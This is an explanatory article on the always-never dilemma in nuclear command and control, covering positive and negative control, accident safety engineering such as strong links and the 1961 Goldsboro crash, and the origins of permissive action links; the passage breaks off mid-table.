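# The always-never dilemma in the control of nuclear weapons

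## What do "always" and "never" require, and why do they conflict?

A state with nuclear weapons needs a way to guard them, decide whether to use them, and send that decision to the crews who would fire them. The people, procedures and equipment that carry warning, decisions and orders are called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. An NC3 system must meet two requirements. The always requirement is that the weapons work whenever a legitimate order comes, even after a surprise attack. The never requirement is that they do not detonate or launch without a legitimate order. Many measures that help meet one requirement make the other harder to meet, and this conflict is called the always-never dilemma.

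The political scientist Peter Feaver gave the dilemma its usual wording in his 1992 book *Guarding the Guardians*. He wrote that nuclear weapons should "always explode in the prescribed fashion when authorized leaders so direct" and "never explode when authorized leaders have not directed their use", as quoted in *Governing the Bomb* (2010), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. To meet the first condition, a state needs forces that survive an attack, weapons that work and strong communications links, while the second requires it to prevent accidents and unauthorised use.

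American officials use nearly the same formula. According to the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the 2020 *Nuclear Matters Handbook*, a weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the President authorises it, and never in any other environment or for any other reason. Insiders call this the "always/never rule". Its "always" is narrower than Feaver's because only the President can give a legitimate order, while the "any other reason" in its "never" covers everything from a lightning strike to a thief.

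### Positive and negative control

Positive control means the measures a state takes to ensure that its weapons work and its crews act when ordered. Negative control means the measures it takes to prevent use without a legitimate order.

SIPRI lists measures for positive control ("always") and negative control ("never"). The positive measures include duplicate communication networks, shielding against electromagnetic pulse (the burst of energy from a nuclear explosion that can wreck electronics), bombers in the air, submarines on patrol and, above all, predelegation, which means authorising commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. The negative measures include guarded stores, staff screening and a two-person rule, under which nobody can carry out a critical step alone. States can also fit permissive action links (PALs), devices that block arming or launch until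 someone enters the right code. They can separate the organisation that watches for attacks from the one that passes orders, or keep warheads in storage under an agency outside the armed forces.

Almost every measure that serves "always" makes "never" harder to guarantee, and vice versa. Keeping bombers on patrol makes them hard to destroy on the ground, but it also exposes the hydrogen bombs they carry to any accident or malfunction of the aircraft. Storing warheads in civilian custody keeps them out of reach of a rogue colonel, but also of a loyal one whose base is minutes from destruction.

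Some American military writers use "positive control" for what Feaver calls negative control. William Burr (2010) of the National Security Archive describes the "Positive Control" system of the Strategic Air Command, which ran American bombers and land-based missiles during the Cold War. Bombers on alert headed for Soviet territory only if they received a coded "go" message, and otherwise turned back. This is negative control in Feaver's terms because it guards against use without an order. It also helped meet the always requirement, since commanders could send bombers up early if they could count on them to return without a "go" message. The Department of Defense uses the phrase more broadly, to cover secure custody of a weapon at all times. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, uses "positive control" to mean the assurance that nuclear weapons can always be used, which is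 the sense that matters for the dilemma.

Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, frames a state's choice between these measures in terms of what happens to its force when the central leadership goes silent. The force fails safe if the weapons stay unusable, and fails deadly if whoever holds them can still use them. Specialists call the first arrangement assertive and the second delegative. A force that fails safe during a real attack has, in Narang's phrase, failed impotent.

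A crew in a submarine or missile bunker that loses contact with its commanders may not be able to tell whether an antenna has broken or the capital has been destroyed. Any fixed rule for what the crew should do will be right in one case and wrong in the other, and the state has to choose the rule beforehand.

### Accidental, unauthorised and mistaken use

The never requirement covers several different failures, and a measure against one of them can be useless against another.

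Accidental use is a detonation or launch that nobody intended, caused by a fault, fire, crash or similar event. For example, a bomber carrying a hydrogen bomb could crash and burn, and the fire could set off a nuclear explosion.

Unauthorised use is deliberate use by someone who lacks the authority to order it, like the general in the film *Dr. Strangelove* who sends his bombers against the Soviet Union on his own initiative.

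Mistaken use occurs when false information leads the proper person to order the use of nuclear weapons, or triggers their use under a rule that is working as designed. For example, a president would be using them mistakenly if he or she retaliated against a missile attack that existed only on the warning screens.

The first danger was real in the 1960s. Burr recounts that American B-52 bombers on airborne alert crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968. Neither crash caused a nuclear explosion, but both spilled radioactive debris, and one bomb was nearly lost off the Spanish coast. The remedies for accidents are to engineer safer weapons and to limit where and how often crews handle them. When the Air Force first tested airborne alert in 1958, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission wanted the flights to use a single base in Maine, so that a crash on take-off or landing could contaminate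 only that base.

A bomb can be well engineered and still be used by a crew without authorization. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *Pressing the Button*, distinguish the authority to use nuclear weapons, which is legal and political, from the ability, which is physical. Authority is normally held much higher in the chain of command than ability. The two-person rule narrows this gap by dividing the ability between people, so that a rogue would need an accomplice. PALs narrow it further by keeping part of the ability, the code, somewhere else. Without either, the only safeguard is the crew's character. Burr cites the memoir of B-52 pilot Don Clawson, who recalled that no electronic interlock kept his crew from arming and dropping their weapons, and who was amazed in retrospect at how completely the system relied on the crews' integrity.

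Locks and second officers do not prevent mistaken use, because the president has the authority to give the order, the codes are genuine, and the officers who turn their keys are following their training. Strictly speaking, mistaken use breaks neither Feaver's conditions nor the Pentagon's, since an authorised leader gave the order and the weapon worked. A country could therefore satisfy both "always" and "never" and still start a nuclear war over a false alarm. The remedies are better sensors, warning staff who do not also pass on the orders, and above all more time to decide, though a country under attack has little of it. In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, a statement to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Feaver (2017) argued that the best reforms would give the president and advisers longer to assess and deliberate.

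The categories sometimes overlap. In the 1962 novel *Fail-Safe*, a fault sends an attack order to American bombers, and the crews carry it out. The attack begins with a fault, but the crews are also following their rules on the basis of false information. Preventing it would require a way to tell real orders from false ones, and each such check might also reject a real order.

### Why deterrence makes "always" valuable

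Weapons that could not detonate would meet the never requirement perfectly. States accept some risk because they want their weapons to deter, and deterrence depends on what an enemy expects to happen after an attack. Feaver told the senators that an adversary who believes a large or clever first strike would leave the American arsenal unusable has a powerful incentive to strike first, and to do it early in a crisis. Such a strike need not destroy many weapons. Decapitation, an attack that kills or cuts off the leaders who can order retaliation, could prevent the use of an intact arsenal if nobody else were able to give the order.

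A weak "always" can therefore make "never" harder to guarantee. Leaders who expect decapitation have reason to act on early and doubtful warning, before they lose the chance to act at all, which raises the risk of mistaken use. Feaver warned that reforms that lengthened deliberation but left the arsenal unusable in a crisis could make nuclear war more likely. He was just as firm about "never", since even one nuclear detonation might start an escalation that threatened civilisation.

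It is hard to establish how close the United States comes to "always", apparently even for the people in charge. Hayes, who directs the Nautilus Institute, examined a 2020 instruction from US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. His institute had obtained the instruction under the Freedom of Information Act. The command's planners calculate the chance that a weapon reaches its target by multiplying the chances that it survives until launch, functions, gets through the defences and does not hit high ground on the way. The command requires the armed services to measure separately the chance that crews receive a valid order and complete every step needed to commit the weapon. This measurement runs from the sending of the message through decoding, authentication and the unlocking of PALs to release. For one airborne radio link to the missile silos, the command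 treats 99 per cent connectivity over a year as satisfactory and anything under 96 per cent as unacceptable.

But planners leave out the figure for orders when they multiply the probabilities. Hayes concludes that the overall probability of carrying out an ordered strike is unknown, and that the planning numbers may give commanders false confidence. He is right about the arithmetic, because omitting one link from a chain of probabilities overstates the result unless that link is certain, and decapitation would attack this one. Outsiders cannot tell how large the overstatement is because the measured results remain classified.

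Strategists have disagreed since the 1950s about how close to certain retaliation has to be. Albert Wohlstetter argued in 1959 that the balance of terror was delicate, and that only costly and sustained effort could produce a force able to survive a first strike. Bernard Brodie and the physicist P. M. S. Blackett had thought deterrence much easier to achieve. If a handful of surviving bombs would ruin the attacker, a moderate chance of retaliation might be enough, and a threat that leaves something to chance can deter as a certain one would. The disagreement matters because the less certain retaliation has to be, the more negative control a state can adopt without weakening deterrence. Lewis and Tertrais offer limited evidence for Brodie and Blackett's view. In their study of nine nuclear-armed states, they found no sign that adversaries regard states that require a collective decision as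 less credible than states that leave the decision to one leader. No enemy has tested any of these arrangements, so the finding concerns reputations and does not show how the systems would perform.

### The conflict in numbers

No state can meet either demand literally. It can only make its weapons more likely to work when their use is ordered, and less likely to detonate by accident or be used without authorization. A small calculation with hypothetical numbers shows why these two probabilities tend to rise and fall together.

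A barrier here is anything that stands between a weapon and its use, such as a lock, a second officer or a radio link that has to deliver a code. Suppose each barrier has a 0.99 probability of opening when there is a genuine order, and a 0.01 probability of opening when there is a fault or a forged message. Suppose also that failures are independent, so a failure at one barrier doesn't make failures at the others more likely.

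With three barriers in series, all three must open to release the weapon. A genuine order gets through with probability 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.970, and a false one with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. With three channels in parallel, any one of them can release the weapon. A genuine order fails only if all three channels fail, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.01³, or 0.999999. A false order gets through if any one channel wrongly accepts it, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99³, or about 0.030.

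| Arrangement | Opens on a genuine order | Opens on a false one |
|---|---|---|
| One barrier | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Three barriers, all must open | 0.970 | 0.000001 |
| Three channels, any one suffices | 0.999999 | 0.030 |

Compared with a single barrier, the series arrangement makes wrongful release ten thousand times rarer but roughly triples the failures to fire. The parallel arrangement does the reverse. In these relative terms, either arrangement gains far more than it loses, so the choice may not seem like a dilemma.

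One reason is that the two columns apply to very different numbers of trials. A government may need to retaliate once, or not at all, whereas faults and false signals continue for as long as the weapons exist. The chance of at least one wrongful release reaches 50 per cent after 23 false signals with the parallel channels, but only about 1 per cent after 10,000 with the series barriers. Over decades of peace, the case for barriers in series is overwhelming.

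A surprise attack makes parallel channels the better arrangement. Suppose the attack destroys enough equipment and kills enough people to cut each barrier's chance of opening on a genuine order from 0.99 to 0.70. Three barriers in series now pass the order with probability 0.34, while three parallel channels still pass it with probability 0.97. An enemy who could estimate the figure for the series arrangement might think a decapitation strike worth the risk. Barriers in series therefore work best in peacetime but worst in the situation for which the state built the arsenal, and an attack would leave only minutes, too little time to rebuild the system.

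The assumption of independence also makes both arrangements look more reliable than they are. If one false order in a thousand involved a stolen code list that could open all three barriers, the one-in-a-million figure would become about one in a thousand. Engineers have ways to address shared causes of failure, including voting designs, and better barriers of any kind improve both columns. But the conflict is over how to arrange the barriers a state has.

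### Civilian control as a third demand

Feaver and Geers (2017), in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, speak of a trilemma because American leaders also wanted the highest level of civilian control over nuclear weapons, far beyond what they required for conventional weapons. This demand often works in the same direction as the never requirement, but it is separate because it concerns who decides. A general might make a prompt, well-informed and even correct decision to retaliate without having the authority to make it.

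The conflict between "always" and "never" appeared at the start of the Cold War. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept physical possession of American nuclear weapons and would hand them over only once civilian leaders had decided to use them. This gave strong protection against unauthorized use, but as the arsenal grew, according to SIPRI, it became cumbersome and also dangerous, because it slowed the response to an attack. In the late 1940s and early 1950s custody passed to the military, and civilian leaders relied instead on personnel rules and electronic devices to keep control over the decision to use the weapons.

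Succession raises the same problem. If the president dies, American law passes the office to the vice president, then the Speaker of the House, then the president pro tempore of the Senate, and then through the cabinet. Feaver and Geers doubt that more than a handful of these people would be ready to manage a nuclear war, even if they survived and could be reached. Command could instead pass quickly down the military chain, which would help meet the "always" requirement but leave the decision to unelected officers. It could also produce what they call "multiple presidents" if contact with a missing leader was restored and then lost again.

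Tight control can also undermine "never", though less obviously. Feaver describes a "paradox of control", in which strict restrictions, especially ones that threaten to stop units from doing their jobs, give those units a reason to invent work-arounds. Civilian leaders then trust a safeguard that their subordinates have quietly loosened. Leaders who keep weapons dismantled and out of military hands in peacetime may also have to release them in a hurry when a crisis comes. Narang worries about this in Pakistan's case, where troops with little experience of nuclear operations might have to manage live weapons safely at the most stressful moment of a war.

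The hardest case is the civilian leader who gives a bad order. In the United States, only the president can order nuclear use, and no one else has to consent. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* treats this arrangement as the American solution to the problem of civilian control, though a precarious one in practice because presidents may defer to military expertise. An officer who balks at a strange order could prevent mistaken use. Lewis and Tertrais mention at least one American submarine captain who indicated that he would insist on confirmation and a justification if he received a launch order in peacetime. But such an officer would be overruling an elected president, and if he hesitated during a real attack, he would also violate the always requirement.

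At the first congressional hearings on the subject, in 1976, George Quester asked whether the country could tighten control over a president without losing the credibility of its deterrent or its control over the military. Lewis and Tertrais give a qualified yes. They would have Congress require the president to consult the vice president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff if time permits, though none of them would have a veto. Feaver told the Senate that some such reforms were worth studying, but he advised great caution before writing any particular fix into law, because the operations are too complex for outsiders to predict the effects of a change.

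## How were weapons kept from exploding in accidents, and what did that cost in reliability?

Crews protected the first American bombs against accidents by keeping the nuclear core apart from the rest of the weapon until shortly before use, so a crash or fire could at worst set off the conventional explosive. In February 1950 the crew of a B-36 with mechanical trouble dropped their weapon into the Pacific and bailed out, and four similar accidents followed that year. In *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, Weaver counts more than 30 further accidents and incidents between 1951 and 1960. He is an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the electrical and safety systems of American nuclear weapons, and he judges that these early accidents carried no risk of a nuclear detonation.

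In the late 1950s designers adopted the sealed pit, in which the factory installs the core (the pit) permanently inside its shell of high explosive. Sealed weapons needed much less maintenance and were better suited to forces on alert (Donnell 2011, *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*). Crews had previously installed a weapon's batteries just before a mission, but Sandia now built in thermal batteries, which stay inert until an electrical pulse heats them. As Stevens (2001) notes in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, a weapon from then on contained everything it needed to detonate throughout its time in the stockpile. Stevens worked on weapon safety for three decades, and his history is partly a memoir of disputes in which he took a side.

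The Strategic Air Command was putting its bombers on alert in the same years. Sealed weapons suited the always requirement very well, but they removed the safeguard that had contributed most to meeting the never requirement. Designers relied on switches instead. A ready/safe switch inside the bomb blocked the arming circuit until the aircraft supplied 28 volts to a small motor that closed the switch. Environmental sensing devices, usually accelerometers or barometers, closed other contacts when they registered the acceleration or air pressure of a real delivery.

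### One-point safety

The detonators of an implosion weapon set off the high explosive at many points at once, so that it squeezes the pit evenly. A crash or fire is more likely to start the explosive at a single point. In a one-point-safe weapon, the resulting lopsided blast produces almost no nuclear yield. American requirements limit that yield to the equivalent of four pounds of TNT, about 1.8 kilograms.

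Military requirements from 1963 set this four-pound ceiling on nuclear yield but gave no maximum probability of exceeding it, and by 1967 people were interpreting them differently. The general understanding was that the risk should be one in a million. Stevens reports an estimate that an explosion starting at one particular point had about one chance in 1,000 of exceeding the ceiling. A defender of the design could argue that an accident had perhaps one chance in 1,000 of starting the explosion at exactly that point, which made the combined risk one in a million. In April 1968 the Defense Department closed this loophole by requiring that the probability of a yield above four pounds not exceed one in a million if the explosive detonated from *any* one point, so designers had to assume that the explosion would begin at the worst possible place.

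One-point safety does not prevent an accident from scattering plutonium. After the explosives in two bombs went off on impact at Palomares, Spain, in 1966, the United States shipped home about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation. Testing a single weapon also does not show how an explosion in it would affect other weapons nearby. Los Alamos scientists found in 1960 that when certain bombs were carried together, an explosion in one might set off nuclear detonations in others, an effect they called "popcorn". They raised the problem again in 1975, according to the National Security Archive (2022), a research group in Washington that obtained Stevens's history under the Freedom of Information Act.

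### The crash at Goldsboro

A one-point-safe bomb will still produce its full yield if stray current fires all the detonators together. Sandia's engineers disagreed in 1955 about how many switches should block that current. Don Cotter wanted a low-voltage switch and a high-voltage one. Lee Hollingsworth, whose group was developing the Mark 39 bomb, wanted only the low-voltage switch. Neither persuaded the other, and both designs entered the stockpile.

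On 24 January 1961 the right wing of a B-52 on airborne alert failed near Goldsboro, North Carolina. The aircraft broke up somewhere between 10,000 and 2,000 feet, and two Mark 39 bombs of about four megatons each fell out. Five of the eight crew members survived.

As the aircraft broke up, it pulled the lanyards and safing pins that normally come out when a crew releases a bomb. One bomb's 100-foot parachute opened and its thermal battery activated. According to two Sandia reports from February 1961, which the National Security Archive summarises, this bomb then went through its normal arming sequence, except that its arm/safe switch was in the safe position. It landed almost intact. The other bomb's parachute failed to open, so its arming sequence stopped early, and it broke apart on impact. Recovery crews dug 50 feet into waterlogged farmland without finding a piece that contained uranium,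 and the Air Force bought the right to control digging there.

Accounts of the accident differ mainly in how much they disclose. The Defense Department's public summary mentions the parachute and the light damage but leaves out the arming sequence. Parker Jones, a Sandia safety supervisor, was far blunter in a 1969 memorandum that Weaver quotes. Jones counted four safety mechanisms and wrote that the break-up and fall had damaged or activated three of them. That left a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" to prevent a catastrophe.

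The sources also describe that switch differently. The National Security Archive calls it the T-249, but in Stevens's history the T-249 is a control box in the aircraft, separate from the motor-driven switch in the bomb. Both descriptions make sense if the crew had left the control at "safe", so that no current reached the switch in the bomb.

Jones knew of several earlier flights on which shorted wires or human error had left that switch enabled. In 1962 a crew unloaded four Mark 28 bombs from an alert aircraft and found their high-voltage switches in the armed position. After seven months a Sandia investigator traced the fault to a loose nut, which had connected an unused heating circuit to an arming line and bypassed the cockpit control. By Jones's count, a similar fault in the B-52 would have left the bomb at Goldsboro with no safeguard.

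Four safeguards had given so little protection because they were not independent. A bomb falling from a disintegrating aircraft undergoes much the same forces as one its crew drops on purpose, so a single accident could operate every device that responded to release and fall, leaving only the switch that depended on a person's decision.

Sandia had already designed a change that would have improved the bomb's behaviour in such a crash. Stevens writes that the modification kit was in the supply pipeline, but the Air Force had not yet installed it. After the crash, the Air Force withdrew this type of bomb from deployment until it had installed the kits. Stevens knew of no procedure for checking that units installed safety modifications on time.

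### Numerical limits

Officials had tried since the 1950s to decide how much risk was acceptable. One Defense Department study assumed that the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major earthquakes. It recommended a maximum annual probability of one in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 for atomic bombs. Other figures followed, and it was often unclear whether they applied to one weapon or to all of them, and to a year or a weapon's lifetime.

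A typical requirement of the time limited the probability of a premature detonation to one in a million, without stating per what. Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, saw that if it meant per weapon, a stockpile of 10,000 weapons carried a national risk of one in 100, which no politician could defend. Sandia's engineers told him that they had meant one in a million for each weapon in each accident. In March 1968 he issued limits that kept this figure for accidents and added a stricter one, one in a billion per weapon, for ordinary life in the stockpile. Under the stricter limit, the total risk for 10,000 weapons was one in 100,000.

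| Situation | Maximum probability | Counted per |
|---|---|---|
| Normal storage and operation, before the pre-arm signal (bombs) or launch (missile warheads) | one in a billion | weapon lifetime |
| Abnormal environment, at the same stage | one in a million | accident or exposure |
| Missile warhead after launch, before the final arming signal | one in 10,000 | warhead |
| High explosive detonates from any one point | one in a million, for a yield above four pounds of TNT | such detonation |

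The Energy Department's later wording, which Donnell quotes, keeps the one-in-a-billion and one-in-a-million figures. Donnell defines an abnormal environment as one in which the weapon must remain safe but need not remain reliable. This considerably reduces the conflict between "always" and "never", because designers must keep a bomb in ordinary storage working but can let one in a burning aircraft become unusable, provided it stays harmless.

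The accident limit does not account for how often accidents happen. Donnell counts 32 American accidents in which explosive detonated or burned, or radioactive material escaped. If each had involved one weapon that just met the limit, the chance of at least one nuclear detonation would have been about one in 31,000. Many of the weapons actually involved were older, and nobody could confirm such a figure for them.

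Engineers could not have proved by experiment that fewer than one weapon in a million would detonate in an accident. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, they would have had to destroy about three million weapons without a single detonation. Even that would have covered only the kinds of accident they had chosen to simulate. Donnell concludes that no number of destructive tests could be enough, given the range of possible accidents.

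### Enhanced nuclear detonation safety

Sandia set up a department in 1968 to find another approach. Its staff began by burning, crushing and short-circuiting components, and the results alarmed them. In a fire, the plastic around a circuit board can char and start to conduct electricity, connecting circuits that the designer had kept apart. An impact can force switches closed. The staff also tried to calculate every way a circuit might fail. To avoid secrecy rules, they used the wiring of an imaginary electric stove, but even that had too many failure paths to analyse.

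By mid-1969, engineers had given up trying to predict how a whole weapon would behave in an accident. They decided instead to make a few parts behave predictably and use those parts to protect the rest. This approach became enhanced nuclear detonation safety.

Designers first put the parts needed for a nuclear detonation, such as the detonators and the firing circuit, inside an exclusion region. Strong barriers around this region form a metal cage that keeps out lightning, static and stray current.

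The arming signals still need a way in, and strong links guard it. A strong link is a mechanical switch that stays open through fire and impact. It closes only when it receives a unique signal, a long pattern of two kinds of pulse in a fixed order. An ordinary motor-driven switch would close on 28 volts, which is readily available on an aircraft. The weapon does not store the unique signal, so the signal has to come from outside, when a crew deliberately arms the weapon. The pattern is not secret, because it is meant to prevent accidents. Separate coded locks protect against deliberate misuse.

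Some strong links use a pattern of 24 pulses, each one of two types. A random sequence of that length would match the pattern about once in 17 million attempts (2²⁴ is 16.8 million). But damaged wiring tends to produce steady currents or regular repetitions rather than random sequences, so designers choose patterns without symmetry or repetition and with nearly equal numbers of the two types.

A weapon typically has one strong link for intent and another for trajectory. The intent link closes when the crew sends a unique signal. The trajectory link closes when environmental sensors detect a genuine flight and trigger a different one. In the B61 bomb, the trajectory signal cannot reach its link until the intent link has received the correct pattern. At Goldsboro, the fall might have triggered the sensors, but it could not have supplied the crew's signal.

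No barrier survives every fire, so the exclusion region also contains weak links, which are parts that the weapon needs to detonate and that fail early and permanently under stress. A capacitor in the firing circuit, for example, can contain a material that melts well below the temperature at which the strong links fail. Engineers place weak and strong links close together so that both are exposed to the same heat. As a fire grows, the weak link fails first and the weapon becomes a dud. Even if the strong links later fail and let current through, the firing circuit will no longer work.

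The one-in-a-million claim assumes that a weapon's safety subsystems fail independently. Engineers can plausibly show that a single subsystem fails in no more than one accident in 1,000, so two would both fail in no more than one in a million, and three in no more than one in a billion. Donnell says weapons usually have at least three safety subsystems, two for abnormal environments and one for normal ones.

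This figure is also too low if a single cause can make both links fail. If one accident in 100,000 were severe enough to defeat both at once, the total would be about 11 in a million, eleven times the limit. If an accident resembled a real flight closely enough to operate the trajectory link, the only remaining protection would be the intent link, with its one in 1,000 chance of failure. Designers use different signals for the two links to reduce such shared failures, and weak links give further protection in a fire. Weaver concedes that true independence is harder to achieve as a weapon grows more complex.

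### What the safeguards cost in reliability

Every strong link also has to close when a crew intends to use the weapon. If, hypothetically, each closed 999 times in 1,000, about two in 1,000 weapons with two strong links in series would be duds. Some strong links lock permanently after one wrong signal. This gives excellent protection against stray current, but a single garbled transmission disables the bomb. Others, such as the MC2969, can be reset for another attempt. The MC2969 uses a longer pattern of 47 pulses, which more than offsets the added risk of accidental closure from repeated attempts.

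The armed forces had worried about reliability long before strong links existed. In 1958 Air Force reviewers warned that anyone who knew a missile warhead's circuits could detonate it with a little equipment and time. Sandia proposed adding a sensor that would keep the circuit open until the warhead decelerated on re-entry. An Army officer, Captain Samuel Skemp, objected that the device might interfere with the Army's own arming equipment at the most critical moment of the flight. The engineers turned the sensor around so that it responded to launch acceleration instead, minutes earlier, and would not interfere with the Army's equipment. The Air Force endorsed the idea, but according to Stevens the Army never accepted the need for it.

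A worse failure justified some of this suspicion. The weapons laboratory at Livermore in California preferred mechanical safing, which keeps a physical safeguard inside the nuclear assembly until a motor moves it. A Livermore physicist designed the first such mechanism in a hurry. The designers tested it in ordinary air, but the sealed warhead contained no oxygen. Under those conditions the sliding metal surfaces needed more force than the spring-wound motor could supply, so the warheads would have failed to explode when the Navy wanted them to. An electric motor might have been strong enough, but Sandia had not obtained enough power from the Navy to run one.

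Stevens does not name the warhead or say how many were likely duds, but his details fit the W47, which Livermore designed for the Navy's Polaris submarine missiles. He records that the fault led to a costly refit and that the Navy was slow to forgive it. Routine testing of stockpiled warheads revealed the problem. An accident may give some warning that a bomb is too easy to set off, but a dud shows no outward sign of its fault, so without those tests the problem might have stayed hidden until a war.

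The episode is stronger evidence against a hurried mechanism and a poor test than against safety devices in general. Livermore continued to favor the approach. After the Palomares crash, an Air Force committee under the physicist Edward Teller called for mechanical safing in all future bombs and warheads, and in existing bombs if feasible. Jack Howard of Sandia urged Teller to think carefully first, because the proposed device would mix protection against accidents with control over who could use the weapon.

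### Why older weapons stayed in service

When Walske issued his limits in 1968, he expected no increase in development time or cost. But almost every weapon in the stockpile of the 1970s needed some alteration to fully meet the new safety design. Only half of the stockpile had the design in 1990, more than twenty years after Sandia's engineers had conceived it.

Money was the main obstacle to rebuilding thousands of finished weapons. Neither the Defense Department nor the laboratories wanted to pay for it, so they introduced the new design as they replaced or modernised old types. Faults were far easier to correct early in production. When tests in the early 1970s exposed a dangerous circuit board in the W72 warhead, the factory had made only about five, and Sandia had them recalled and fitted with fuses.

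The expense was also hard to justify because no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, wrote that seven air-delivered weapons had safety problems and should be retired or refitted. Sandia's staff took burned circuit boards to Washington to make the case. Stevens recalls that defence officials were angry, taking the display as an attack on their management of the stockpile, and that they mostly responded by delaying. One of the angriest was Don Cotter, by then a Pentagon official, who had argued for the extra switch in 1955.

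The need to keep weapons ready for use could lead the military to bypass the new safety hardware. Ageing F-4 fighters on alert in Europe carried the B61-5 bomb, which had the new safety features, but the aircraft could not send the unique signal in flight. The ground crew could either send it before take-off or turn a bypass switch on the bomb's case. The Air Force chose to set the bypass when it loaded the bombs, which left them on peacetime alert without one of their two protections against accidental detonation. If each protection had a one in 1,000 chance of failing in an accident, the bypass made a detonation a thousand times more likely. Stevens argued for leaving the strong link open until the crew entered the codes for use, and took the dispute to higher officials.

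Between 1968 and 1970, engineers at Sandia and Los Alamos studied a bomb whose explosive would not detonate even in a severe accident. This would also have kept its plutonium from scattering. The bomb would have been several inches wider than an ordinary one and correspondingly heavier, and Stevens doubted that the Air Force would want it.

The longest dispute was over the W69, the warhead of a short-range missile that B-52s carried on alert. Senior officials in the Pentagon and the Energy Department avoided questions about its safety through the 1980s. Then Senator John Glenn took an interest, the directors of the weapons laboratories testified to Congress, and the *Washington Post* published the story. By the end of 1990, Defense Secretary Richard Cheney had permanently forbidden crews to load the missile on alert bombers in peacetime.

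## How do permissive action links work, and why did the armed forces resist them?

In late 1960 five members of the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons, inspected more than fifteen installations in Europe where American nuclear weapons stood ready for NATO, the Western military alliance. They visited eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. On some runways they found aircraft that could take off at the first warning, with American nuclear bombs aboard and allied pilots in the cockpits. American law required the United States to keep possession of those bombs, but in at least one case the only evidence of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine.

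Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who travelled with the group, asked a sentry how he would stop a pilot who decided to take off. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead. Gizmodo places the exchange, which Agnew recounted years later, in West Germany and quotes his advice as "shoot at those things and don't worry about it". Shooting the bomb might have set off the explosive and scattered plutonium, but if the bomb was one-point safe, it would have produced almost no nuclear yield.

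Agnew called what he saw a "token custodial arrangement", according to The National Interest's *When to Shoot a Nuclear Bomb With Your Gun*. Chet Holifield, the congressman who had led the tour, wrote to President Kennedy on 15 February, describing the custody of the weapons as "fictional" and warning of both accidents and unauthorised use (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1961).

The safety switches of the time guarded against fires, crashes and stray current. They would not have stopped a disloyal pilot, who could have flown to a target and operated them in the normal way to drop the bomb. Strong links and unique signals, which came later, have the same limit because the signal is not secret. Agnew proposed an electronic lock with a code that only Americans would hold. His memorandum of January 1961 described a small coded receiver deep inside the weapon, with a cable leading to a socket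 on the outside. The receiver would interrupt the arming circuits until someone sent it the right signal.

### Kennedy's order of June 1962

The Federation of American Scientists' *NSAM List* includes an April 1961 directive on protecting NATO's weapons in Europe against unauthorised use. OpEdNews reports that a task force studying the matter that year found the safeguards on weapons under American control adequate, but recommended steps to prevent anyone from seizing the weapons assigned to allied forces. In October, Sandia's engineers called for coded controls and a two-person rule. According to the National Security Archive, Stevens added a warning to their report that the manuals and training courses were thorough enough to teach a disloyal soldier how the weapons worked, and he wanted the laboratories to circulate fewer, less detailed manuals.

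Kennedy's order, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), followed on 6 June 1962. Historians usually call it NSAM 160, short for National Security Action Memorandum 160. An attached memorandum by Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, set out the options and listed four aims for a lock, from easiest to hardest. The first was to stop a single psychotic individual, and the second was to meet the legal and political requirement of American control. The third was to prevent American or allied troops from using the weapons without authority during a crisis or in combat. The fourth was to make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that had seized it.

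Wiesner thought the available equipment would probably stop a lone psychotic and would deter misuse by troops. It would not stop someone who had captured a weapon and had time to work on it. That would require a mechanism that destroyed the weapon when somebody tampered with it, which engineers had not yet developed.

The Atomic Energy Commission recommended an electromechanical lock with a preset numerical code for aircraft bombs and longer-range missiles. Bombs that could not easily take this lock would, as a stopgap, get a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, without which the weapon could not fire. Crews would keep the plugs for these bombs, and for short-range missiles and artillery shells, in safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner had no hardware to offer for the Davy Crockett, a missile that posed a special problem because it was so small and might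 be so close to the front.

Wiesner estimated the cost of five programmes for installing the links. The smallest would cover the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs on allied alert aircraft, at a cost of about $3 million, and would be finished by June 1963. Kennedy chose the largest, which covered every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO in Europe, whether in American or allied hands, including the bombs for carrier aircraft in European waters. Wiesner expected it to cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

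When the Cuban missile crisis began four months after the order, the Jupiters in Turkey still had no locks. American troops held the warheads, but Turkey controlled the missiles. On Kennedy's instructions, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered the American commander there to destroy the missiles if anyone tried to launch them without the president's permission. The following March, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the locks the administration's highest priority.

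### From combination locks to coded switches

The government still keeps most technical details of PALs secret. The public record consists of a few declassified papers, congressional testimony, and books and articles by people who had access to the programme or interviewed those who did. These sources describe the following types of PAL.

| Type | Code length | Typical weapons | Main features |
|---|---|---|---|
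| Mechanical combination lock | 3 digits, later 4 or 5 | Artillery shells, atomic mines, short-range missiles | Blocks a circuit or access to a part; two people can each hold half the code |
| Category A | 4 digits | Pershing missile | Electromechanical switch; the crew plugs in a portable device to enter the code |
| Category B | 4 digits | Bombs | Crew can enter the code from the cockpit; staff can relock the weapon and change the code; later models limit the number of tries |
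| Category C | 6 digits | Uncertain | Limited tries; possibly a late version of Category B |
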